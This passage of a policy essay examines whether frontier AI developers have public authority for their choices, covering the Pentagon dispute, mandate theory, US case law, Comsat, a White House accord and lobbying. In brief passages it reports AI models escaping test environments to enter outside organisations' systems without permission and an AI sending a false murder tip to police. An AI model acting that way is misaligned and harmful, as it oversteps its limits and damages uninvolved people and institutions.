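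Parts of the executive branch also sometimes disagree with each other. A CNN report carried by KEYT in August described a power struggle over AI oversight involving the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the White House's cyber office. Anthropic was working closely with the White House while fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. A company that wanted to defer to "the government" on whether Anthropic was dangerous would have had to choose which office to defer to.

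The argument also applies to elected governments outside the United States. When Altman said in March that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* pointed out that OpenAI operates almost everywhere in the world. Canadian officials had just questioned the company for not telling the authorities about a user its systems had flagged, who later committed a mass shooting. If elected governments should outrank companies, Canada's government should outrank OpenAI in Canada, and OpenAI will sometimes face two elected governments that want different things.

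The most sensible reading of Altman is that companies should defer to the law, and to officials only when they act within it. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that he told staff he would rather go to jail than follow an order he believed was unconstitutional. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as "terrified" of AI companies that act as if they had more power than the government, and equally of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Limiting deference to lawful orders makes the argument more attractive, but someone then has to say what the law permits.

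### When the law is unclear

The purchased data is a good test because its use is legally unclear. On 28 February Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", although its contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Within days OpenAI had negotiated a ban on deliberately using such data to track Americans. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

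So OpenAI also restricted something that officials might lawfully do. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that Altman went further in his answers on X, pledging that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". That means Altman would follow his own reading of the Constitution over that of the elected officials who had changed the law, at least until a court ruled. He and Amodei seem to disagree more about how many such limits a company should set, and how to enforce them, than about whether it may set any.

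Companies still have some reason to defer when the law is uncertain. Officials have to act on some reading of it before any court rules, and they can lose their jobs if they get it badly wrong. The case for deferring is strong when a court can repair the mistake later, for example by ordering a refund. It is much weaker for secret surveillance, because people who don't know that an agency is watching them can't sue, so a supplier that waits for a ruling may never get one.

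### Refusing to sell

Luckey framed the dispute as the question "Do we believe in democracy?" Wiblin replies that Luckey conflates civilian control of the armed forces, which a democracy needs, with a state power to force people to work on projects they oppose. Wiblin associates that power with countries like China and North Korea.

A locksmith who refuses to help the police open journalists' homes is making a decision about her own work, because the police can call another locksmith and go ahead with any legal search. But if she makes every lock in the city and designs them so that no police key can open a journalist's door, she is deciding where the police may go, whatever a judge has ordered.

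In February 2026 the Pentagon could replace Anthropic fairly easily. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argued that the leading models performed about equally well, and that users preferred the best of them to the tenth best only about six times in ten. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, which no supplier could withdraw. OpenAI agreed within hours to replace Anthropic. The change caused some difficulty because the military had come to depend on Claude, but Wiblin notes that the existing contract prevented Anthropic from cutting it off suddenly. If one developer's models became much better than the rest, its refusals would constrain the government much more, and the case for making it defer would be stronger.

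OpenAI has refused military work too. Altman said it had turned down earlier classified deals that Anthropic accepted, and that until that week it had planned to do only unclassified work. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, said in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that he would prefer his employer not to be the one working on weapons or spying. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, hardly anyone would have accused it of trying to run the military.

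Luckey could answer that staying out is different from selling with conditions, because a company that stays out leaves no terms for anyone to interpret in the middle of a war. That is true, and it gives the department a good reason to reject conditional offers, but officials had accepted this one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* observes that Anthropic's restrictions were in the original contract and that the Pentagon wanted to change them. Deferring to officials would therefore have meant keeping the limits in 2025 and dropping them in 2026. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might even welcome such limits as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor.

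### What the companies still decide

OpenAI gave up less than Altman's answers suggest. During the same session on X, Mulligan said the company controls "how we train the models and what types of requests the models refuse". OpenAI added on LinkedIn that it could change its safeguards at its own discretion if the model failed to refuse things it should, and that this gave it "far more influence over outcomes" than a fixed contract term would.

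Rozenshtein objects to companies limiting the government through the design of their products, and these controls are a clear case. They include filters that OpenAI can adjust after the contract is signed, whereas Anthropic's disputed limits were written terms that officials could read before signing. However, the department agreed to this arrangement, so OpenAI isn't imposing it.

The gap is much wider in development. Altman proposed to leave elected leaders only decisions about how the military uses finished models. He did not offer to let them decide which models OpenAI trains or how fast it develops them.

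OpenAI's Astra model is an example of a company making these decisions itself. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported in September that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability. OpenAI defined that level, judged that Astra had reached it, and continued towards release with safeguards it considered suitable. The Trump administration reviewed the model first, under a framework that can give officials up to 30 days' access. The process was voluntary ("But we of course did it," said Altman), and the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Altman told Axios that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon and that people should think about the effects on society. He treated the models' arrival as settled and asked everyone else to prepare for it.

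Officials sometimes intervene in a release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that, for security reasons, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. By then Anthropic had already decided to train Mythos and had chosen its first users. A company that accepts such an objection can honestly say it deferred to the government on that release, but it still made the earlier choices itself.

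The first premise of the deference argument is as true of decisions about AI development as of military ones. If Altman shouldn't judge a lawful air strike because nobody elected him, it is hard to see why that matters less when he decides how soon everyone must live with a more dangerous model. The decision about the model may affect far more people, including many who will never deal with the Pentagon.

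A company can answer that an air strike uses the state's power, while training a model falls under the ordinary right to trade. That difference is real, but a company that relies on it can't also claim that its development plans carry voters' authority, because its argument is that those plans don't need that authority.

A company might say instead that it would gladly defer to government on development but has received no instructions. It can't follow a decision that nobody has made, but then the decision is the company's own, and obeying the government on other matters doesn't give that decision public sanction.

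Perhaps deference is evidence of good character. A company that yields to officials on the use of its models might also yield on development if they asked, and OpenAI's cooperation with the review of Astra supports this. Such deference is a reason to trust the company more, and it may increase the company's believed legitimacy. But the company would still need public authorisation to develop its models.

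Altman said in the same session on X that he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he considered this unlikely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Officials would then decide what to train and when, so deference would cover development. Companies also have some influence over how much the government decides. In August SiliconANGLE reported that Altman disagreed with Amodei's calls for more regulation, though OpenAI had asked Congress in June to require some evaluations. A company may oppose a law in good faith and obey it once it passes. But if it helps to prevent the government from making a decision, it can't then cite its respect for the government as authority for making that decision itself.

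### Leaving it to Congress

Rozenshtein and Castro, whose think tank counts corporations among its supporters, both concluded before Hegseth's deadline that Congress should settle these questions, not Hegseth or Amodei. Rozenshtein argues that the rules for military AI should not depend on the ethics of whoever runs a company or the politics of whoever runs the Pentagon. He adds that Anthropic's refusal can't restrain the government, which will buy from someone else. Only a statute would still apply after a change of supplier or president.

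Congress already regulates military purchasing in detail, and Rozenshtein suggests that it also specify which AI systems the military may buy, on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell to the government. Castro would leave the Pentagon with the final say over lawful use but wants it to publish detailed doctrine on human control and accountability. He thinks built-in safeguards are compatible with that authority because they can catch mistakes that an agency's own oversight misses. Schneier and Sanders want new limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare, and stronger legal protection for companies that sell to the government.

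Hegseth has more authority than Amodei because Congress has given the defence secretary the power to choose suppliers and negotiate terms. A defender of the Pentagon could add that Congress is able to restrict the military and has chosen not to do so here. But the power to buy software gives Hegseth little authority to decide how far the state may use AI to watch its own citizens.

The usual reply is that Congress is too slow. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) that an AI law passed in 2024 would have been badly out of date by March 2026, because few outsiders in 2024 were thinking about autonomous agents. He also thinks most representatives know little about AI. Altman told Axios that when he first testified in 2023, he expected Congress to set up a basic framework, but it had not done so by September 2026. Asad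 Ramzanali, a technology official in the Biden administration, said in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) that other countries had updated their privacy and antitrust laws while the United States "didn't do any of it".

Cowen's point applies well to technical rules, such as how to test a model, but less well to rules about what the state may do to people. If Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring any agency to get a warrant before buying an American's location history, the rise of AI agents would have made that law more useful. The law would also have settled much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

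For decisions that legislators can't foresee, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes instead that Congress name certain high-risk areas of government in advance, and that the executive branch need its approval before deploying AI in any of them. Legislators could then judge an actual system instead of guessing what the technology will look like in two years. Waiting for approval would cause delays, which might be serious in a war, and a Congress that struggles to pass laws might struggle to approve deployments too. But if Congress failed to act, the executive branch couldn't go ahead with the deployment.

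These proposals deal with how the government uses AI. If Congress adopted all of them, the military's use of Claude or ChatGPT would have a much firmer democratic basis than it has now, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still decide for themselves what to train next.

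## When a private company may claim public authority

Congress has sometimes given a private company a public job, so private ownership alone doesn't rule out a mandate. Government support becomes a mandate when it meets five conditions:

- **A source with the power to confer it.** Whoever grants the right must have it to give. A mayor can't license a nuclear power station.
- **A recognised procedure.** The grant must come through a process that the society accepts as a way of making such decisions, such as a vote on a bill.
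- **A defined scope.** An outsider must be able to tell what the company may do and where its permission ends.
- **Continuing accountability.** The company must answer to the public or its representatives for how it uses the right.
- **The possibility of withdrawal.** The public or its representatives must be able to take the right back, even if the company objects.

Source, procedure and scope matter when a company receives the right. Accountability and withdrawal matter for as long as the company uses it.

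### Where the conditions come from

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) describes a common account of what makes somebody a representative, the authorisation account, which she traced to Thomas Hobbes. On this account, a representative has been given a right to act, and the people who gave it become responsible for what he does. Hobbes added that if they limit the right, they are responsible only for acts within the limits. A woman who authorises her solicitor to sell her house must honour that sale, but if he also sells her car, she need not honour the sale of the car. This account explains why a mandate needs someone to grant it and a defined range of acts that it covers.

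On the accountability view, a representative must eventually answer to the people he acts for. Elections make politicians answer to voters. Accountability requires that people be able to withdraw a representative's authority, because an official who can never lose his post can ignore the public's questions.

Pitkin thought both accounts inadequate because one describes how representation begins and the other how it ends, but neither tells a representative what to do in between. She held that representing people means acting in their interests and responding to their wishes. Her criticism also applies to the five conditions, since a company could meet all of them and still serve the public badly. But a mandate only determines whether the company had the right to act. If the results are poor, the public can use its power to question the company and, in the end, dismiss it.

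The condition about procedure draws most on the work of the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), he argued that winning an election does not show that voters approve of a president's policies, because a vote shows which candidate someone preferred but not why. Presidents since Andrew Jackson have claimed such approval. After the 1980 election, commentators credited Ronald Reagan with a mandate for sweeping change, although he had won just under 51% of the popular vote.

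A candidate can win an election even though most voters disagree with her on every issue, a result voting theorists call Ostrogorski's paradox. Suppose five equal groups of voters care about three issues. Two groups disagree with the candidate on all three. Each of the other three groups agrees with her on two issues and disagrees on one, which is different for each group. If people vote for whoever they agree with more often, she wins 60% of the vote, even though 60% of voters disagree with her on each issue.

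Dahl concluded that elections give presidents and members of Congress the same authority to seek their policies by constitutional means. Public approval of a policy therefore has to come from lawmaking, not from the president's account of what the election meant.

A statute binds people because the constitution gives the legislative procedure the power to decide. Dahl's argument therefore doesn't undermine statutes, even though members of Congress also win their seats on a bundle of issues and a statute is no better evidence of what the public wants. *Mandate Politics* (2006), by Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson, raises a more practical objection. It found that members of Congress changed how they voted for some months after elections that people widely read as mandates. Presidential mandates are real in that sense, but the change in voting is an effect of people believing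 the mandate is legitimate.

The philosopher Chiara Cordelli comes closest to the case of companies in *The Privatized State* (2020), which considers private firms that run prisons, welfare programmes and other public services. No contract can settle every case in advance, so a welfare contractor may have to decide whether a missed appointment deserves a warning or the loss of a month's benefits. Following Kant, she argues that nobody, however wise, may decide other people's rights and duties on his own judgement alone, because that makes them subject to his will. A public official avoids this objection only if his decisions count as made in everyone's name, and a firm only if valid authorisation covers the decisions it actually makes and public rules and supervision guide its discretion. Cordelli also thinks a government has no right to hand over certain powers.

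Critics can reply that civil servants use discretion too. A claimant who loses her benefits may not care whether her caseworker works for the state or a contractor, particularly if both would apply the same rule in the same way. Much of ordinary government would fail a strict reading of Cordelli's standard. The objection is strong for caseworkers, who choose between a few options that officials have written down, but much weaker for a frontier developer, because no official has narrowed its most important choices.

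### How American law treats similar claims

American courts have often decided whether a private party could rely on the government's authority. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor building dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government washed away about 95 acres of a family's land. The family sued the contractor. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable if its authority "was validly conferred", meaning that Congress had the power to order the work and the contractor had done what it was told. The family could instead seek compensation from the government, which, as in Hobbes's account, took on responsibility for the acts it had authorized.

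A contractor loses this protection when it goes beyond the government's instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), an advertising company had arranged recruiting texts for the Navy. The Navy had approved messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, but one reached a man who said he had not agreed. The company could not claim the government's immunity for messages that the Navy had not approved. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could presumably not claim immunity through its defence contract if a model it had trained for its own customers damaged somebody's computers.

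Other cases concern laws that give private parties power over other people. A 1935 statute let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half the miners set maximum working hours for the whole industry by agreement. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people given the power often had interests opposed to those of the people they could bind. Congress then rewrote the law so that producers only proposed prices and a public commission set them, and the Court upheld the new version in 1940.

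*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how much help a private body may give a government agency. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the payments. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the commission kept the final decision. Sceptics point out that under the commission's rules the company's figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. If the commission never intervened, the company would in practice make the final decision.

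In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and instead support existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). If Congress made the leading developers' own standards binding on their smaller rivals, it would come close to what the Court struck down in 1936. To avoid that, a public body would have to review the standards and be able to reject them.

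The law of agency deals with people who act for others. Suppose a man tells a timber merchant that he buys wood for the local hotel. If the hotel has let him place orders before, it may have to pay for this one too, even if it never authorised it. Lawyers call this apparent authority. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a legal summary that American judges often rely on, the merchant's belief must be traceable to something the hotel did, so the man can't create apparent authority through his own claims.

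A company can't establish that it acts for the public by saying so in a press release. A president's praise looks more like evidence from the public itself, but a president is also the public's agent and can't enlarge his own authority by describing it generously. Courts apply this limit strictly to lesser officials. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent had told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat qualified for insurance, although a regulation excluded it. When drought destroyed the crop, the farmers got nothing. The Supreme Court said that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his powers.

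None of this law determines whether a frontier developer has a mandate. *Yearsley* is a defence against paying damages. The private-delegation cases restrict what Congress may do, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on that ground since 1936. Agency law determines who must honour a contract, but a company that boasts of public backing usually isn't trying to bind the public. No court would hear a complaint that OpenAI had exaggerated its public backing. The cases are useful because judges in disputes unrelated to AI repeatedly asked the same questions of people who claimed the government's authority: who had granted it, whether the grantor had the power to do so, and how far it went.

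### A company that had a mandate

By the summer of 1962 the United States could put communications satellites into orbit, but it had not decided who should run a commercial system. President Kennedy proposed a private corporation. A group of senators wanted public ownership, because taxpayers had paid for much of the research and AT&T, the telephone monopoly, seemed likely to dominate a private company. They filibustered until the Senate voted 63 to 27 to cut off debate, which it had not done since 1927. The Senate then passed the bill 66 to 11. The House had already passed its own version 354 to 9.

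The Communications Satellite Act created the Communications Satellite Corporation, known as Comsat, as a profit-making company that was not a government agency. Its authority came from Congress, which has the constitutional power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce and which passed the act as an ordinary statute after a long public argument. The public's representatives clearly meant to give Comsat its job, because they had considered the alternative and voted it down.

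Congress also defined Comsat's job, which was to own and operate the American share of a commercial satellite system, alone or with foreign partners. When Comsat wanted to sell directly to large customers, the FCC ruled in 1966 that it should mostly sell capacity to the telephone and telegraph companies. Comsat's importance to the nation did not entitle it to a bigger business.

Comsat's accountability was weaker. The FCC regulated its rates, and the company had to report to Congress every year. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, with the Senate's consent. But the telephone and telegraph companies, which were also its main customers, elected six, and the other shareholders elected six, so the president's appointees could be outvoted every time. In 1969 Congress amended the act to reduce the telephone companies' seats as they sold their shares.

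Congress could make that amendment because it had expressly reserved the right to repeal or change the act at any time. In 2000 it used that right more drastically and took away most of Comsat's special status. By then several private operators could do the same work. Lockheed Martin bought the company soon afterwards.

If a critic in 1965 had asked what gave Comsat the right to run the country's satellites, its president could have pointed to the statute. The senators who lost in 1962 may have been right that public ownership would have been better, but even a bad decision can give a company a mandate.

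### The White House accord as a mandate

The accord that President Trump signed with six technology leaders on 29 September 2026 is the nearest equivalent for today's frontier developers. Trump even compared it to "a constitution", as Basu reported. Its full title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

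- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports

In early October, Trump named four officials to lead an oversight body called the Super Intelligence Force. (He had ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".) The force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

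An elected president can meet business leaders, praise them and tell his officials what to do, but it is much less clear that he can decide alone who may build a technology that endangers the public. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Andrew Ferguson, one of the four officials leading the new Super Intelligence Force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. As chair, he can demand documents from them because Congress gave the commission the power to do so. The force has no similar power from Congress.

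**Procedure.** The leaders signed the accord at a lunch, and Trump published it on his social media site. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, attended the meeting. His attendance did not make the accord law. There was no bill, hearing or period for public comment, and Microsoft and Amazon, which had representatives in the room, declined to sign.

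The accord covers how a company should check its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. It neither limits nor authorises what a company may build or how quickly. If it were read as authorisation, it would let companies do anything provided they audit themselves. Hobbes thought people could grant a sovereign unlimited authority of that kind, but few democrats would agree.

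The wording also makes it harder to call the accord a mandate, because it assigns responsibility to the companies. The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised them for "accepting responsibility". The contractor in *Yearsley* escaped liability because it was carrying out the government's decision, whereas a company that accepts full responsibility for its own technology has presented its decisions as its own.

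As signed, the accord made each company answer mainly to its own directors. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The arrangement became stricter after Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and the Super Intelligence Force added that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). In early December it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

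These demands may work. The administration has already placed export controls on one Anthropic model and excluded the company from defence contracts, so a developer would be foolish to ignore what officials want. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Companies therefore answer to the executive more than the word "voluntary" suggests. But they do so because officials could make life difficult for them, which leaves neither the companies nor anyone else with settled rules to hold those officials to.

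Around the time of its June executive order on AI, the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, which it called "government overreach", according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). A company can't easily cite White House oversight as public supervision when the White House denies conducting it.

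Trump could renounce the accord at any time. That would embarrass the companies but take away none of their rights, because the accord gave them none. Comsat, by contrast, lost something when Congress changed its statute in 2000. The companies could also leave the accord, though this would bring bad publicity and perhaps anger the president.

The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start". He may be right, and outside audits could prevent accidents. But the accord's source, procedure and scope give a company little basis for citing it as public authority.

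### In defence of executive backing

A supporter of the arrangement could argue that this is too legalistic. Americans elected Trump, who had been open about his views. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and support AI development in its place, and Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. Presidents have always promoted industries they thought important, and voters can punish a decision not to restrict a technology. Congress has also had years to pass Comsat-style legislation for AI if the public wanted it.

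Much of this is correct. A president has the power to encourage AI companies, and officials may do so on his behalf. Their encouragement is also better evidence of public consent than anything a company could produce by itself. A developer that says the elected administration wants American AI to succeed is telling the truth.

Dahl's argument weakens the rest. AI took up a couple of sentences in the platform, and Trump won 49.8% of the popular vote. Nobody knows how many of those voters had read the sentences, or how many would have accepted the systems that companies were building two years later. Trump could repeal the order without their agreement, because presidents may repeal executive orders. He would need much more than that power to treat their votes as a decision about private companies' plans.

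Congress's silence doesn't give a company public authority. Legislators may do nothing because they approve, can't agree, or are busy. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that 11 AI bills had passed through committee and none had reached the House floor. With those bills waiting, the House's inaction is hard to read as satisfaction with current law.

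Even if the president's support did express the will of the public, it would still be support for an industry. A government that wants more houses hasn't approved every builder's plans. The four-step argument from state support to public sanction would still fail at the step that treats general support as approval of each company's decisions.

### Business that needs no mandate

A better reply for the companies is that they don't need a mandate. In a free country, people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. The makers of the first spreadsheet did not have to win a vote or show that the public wanted it. If training a large model is legal, demanding democratic authorisation looks like demanding that strangers approve one's work.

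An AI developer that obeys the law, sells to willing customers and claims no special standing does nothing improper by operating without a mandate. Critics often object that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. The same is true of the heads of car companies, and being unelected does not by itself make their decisions wrongful.

A company that gives this answer must accept that every firm, even a badly run one, has the right to do lawful business, and that this right carries no public prestige. The right also depends entirely on current law. Companies that made leaded petrol operated lawfully until governments banned it.

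The freedom to trade rests partly on consent. A customer who buys a bad spreadsheet chose it and can stop using it, but people who never dealt with the seller made no such choice. AI has already harmed some of these people. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and got into the systems of uninvolved organisations without permission. OpenAI and Meta have reported similar incidents.

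Such harms don't by themselves mean that a developer needs permission in advance. Cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and the law deals with this mostly through safety standards, insurance and lawsuits. If AI accidents stay about as serious as they have been so far, the same tools should be enough, and a developer could reasonably say that it answers for its mistakes in court like any other business.

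Lawsuits don't deter a company enough when the damage could be greater than it can pay. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a model will help to cause a disaster that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths, mostly of people who aren't customers. If it happened and a court awarded $10 million for each death, less than the value US regulators commonly place on a life, the company would owe $10 trillion. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. The company would lose everything, and the victims' families would still go without most of the compensation. It therefore has too little reason to avoid the disaster, however well the courts work afterwards.

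Governments usually respond to dangers of this size by requiring companies to get permission first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own nuclear reactors in the United States, but only under a federal licence that regulators can revoke. The drug and aircraft industries face similar rules. Companies in these industries remain private and still make a profit, but they cannot decide by themselves that their product is safe enough for other people.

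If catastrophic AI is a fantasy, the comparison with reactors is absurd and the lawful-business reply succeeds almost completely. But the companies would find it hard to argue that it is a fantasy. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in a prospectus, but Amodei has said much the same for years in essays he was not legally required to write.

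A company that imposes large risks on outsiders therefore does need public authorisation, though a narrower kind than the companies' grander language implies. A utility with a reactor licence may run that reactor, but it has no mandate to lead the nation's energy policy and doesn't need one. A frontier developer with a licence for a dangerous model would be in the same position. Until a legislature requires such a licence, training the model remains legal, and the legislature is at least as much at fault as the company.

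### Laws that would confer authority

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues find that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be tested, and the government could block dangerous ones. Unlike the White House's March recommendations, all three would create a new public body with power over AI.

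The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Trahan has since revised the bill, which is now the least prescriptive of the three. A company that met its requirements could fairly say that it had followed the law, but not that the government had approved its plans.

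Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would be authorisation in the full sense. Congress would grant the authority through a statute, each approval would cover a particular model, and the developer would answer to a regulator with legal powers. If the regulator could also revoke an approval, as it can a reactor licence, the arrangement would satisfy all five conditions. A company could then truthfully tell a critic that the public's representatives had set up a process and that its model had passed.

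The company could say this only about releasing the model, not about building it or using it internally beforehand. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would cover some of those earlier decisions by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Congress could also approve a particular AI system more directly. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI has proposed that the executive branch be required to get Congress's consent before using AI in sensitive areas, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results, and its permitted users and uses. Congress could amend the plan and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill.

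O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, since a system that does the work of a whole department may matter more than the department's head. Under his proposal, Congress could set an expiry date, require regular reports, and make the approval end if any condition is breached. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Few company announcements about government support describe anything this specific.

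O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with its own technical experts to help Congress judge such systems. He also notes that early Congresses decided how many soldiers the army should have and what they should eat each day. The precedent shows that legislators can handle detail, although AI systems, unlike rations, change every few months.

His proposal covers only the government's own use of AI, and he would let agencies develop and test systems without a vote, because otherwise they would have nothing to show Congress. Congress could hold a similar vote on whether a company may train a model beyond a certain level of danger. That would be harder, because legislators would have to judge a system that did not yet exist, and a regulator applying a statute would probably do it better.

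Congress can speak only for Americans, whichever method it chooses. Comsat faced this limit because its satellites were useless without ground stations and customers abroad. Other governments joined the system through international agreements in 1964, and each decided for its own country. A frontier developer with an American licence would need similar agreements before it could claim authority anywhere else.

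## How companies shape the support they cite, and what they use it to ask for

A job applicant gives an employer a glowing reference. The employer later finds out that the applicant chose the referee, paid him for the letter and suggested some of the wording. The letter may still be accurate, but the referee would probably have praised her even if she were bad at the job, so the employer learns little from it.

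A hypothetical example shows how much paying a referee can weaken his praise as evidence. Suppose half of all applicants are good. If an independent referee praises 90% of the good applicants and 20% of the bad ones, an applicant he praises has an 82% chance of being good. If a paid referee praises 95% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones, that chance is only 56%.

An official's support for an AI company is weaker evidence that the company deserves it, or that the public agrees, if the company helped pay for his campaign, hired his former colleagues and supplied the arguments in his speech. His support still isn't evidence against the company, since an honest official may like both the help and the technology.

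Independence matters less for a mandate, which depends on who granted a right and by what procedure. A statute is valid even if Congress passed it after heavy lobbying. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court even protected land titles that rested on a Georgia law whose supporters had taken bribes. But most of the support that frontier developers cite is endorsement, which gives them no rights, so its value lies in what it shows about them.

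### Lobbying

The watchdog group POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic are catching up with much older companies in lobbying spending. According to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the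 most of any large technology company.

These lobbying totals don't show what the companies wanted, because federal disclosure forms list the issues and bills lobbyists worked on and the offices they contacted, but not which side they took. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so part of Anthropic's $3.53 million may have gone towards arguing for oversight that other developers were lobbying against.

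### Campaign money

The companies' executives and investors have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

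A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's associated non-profit. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections, while Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

By Gage's count, super PACs that favour stricter AI rules had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by 6 November, and those that favour light regulation had spent $27.9 million. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The $44.4 million includes spending by smaller groups that draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Neither figure includes non-profits that don't disclose their spending. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates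 attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thinks the visible spending by pro-AI groups is probably a small part of the total.

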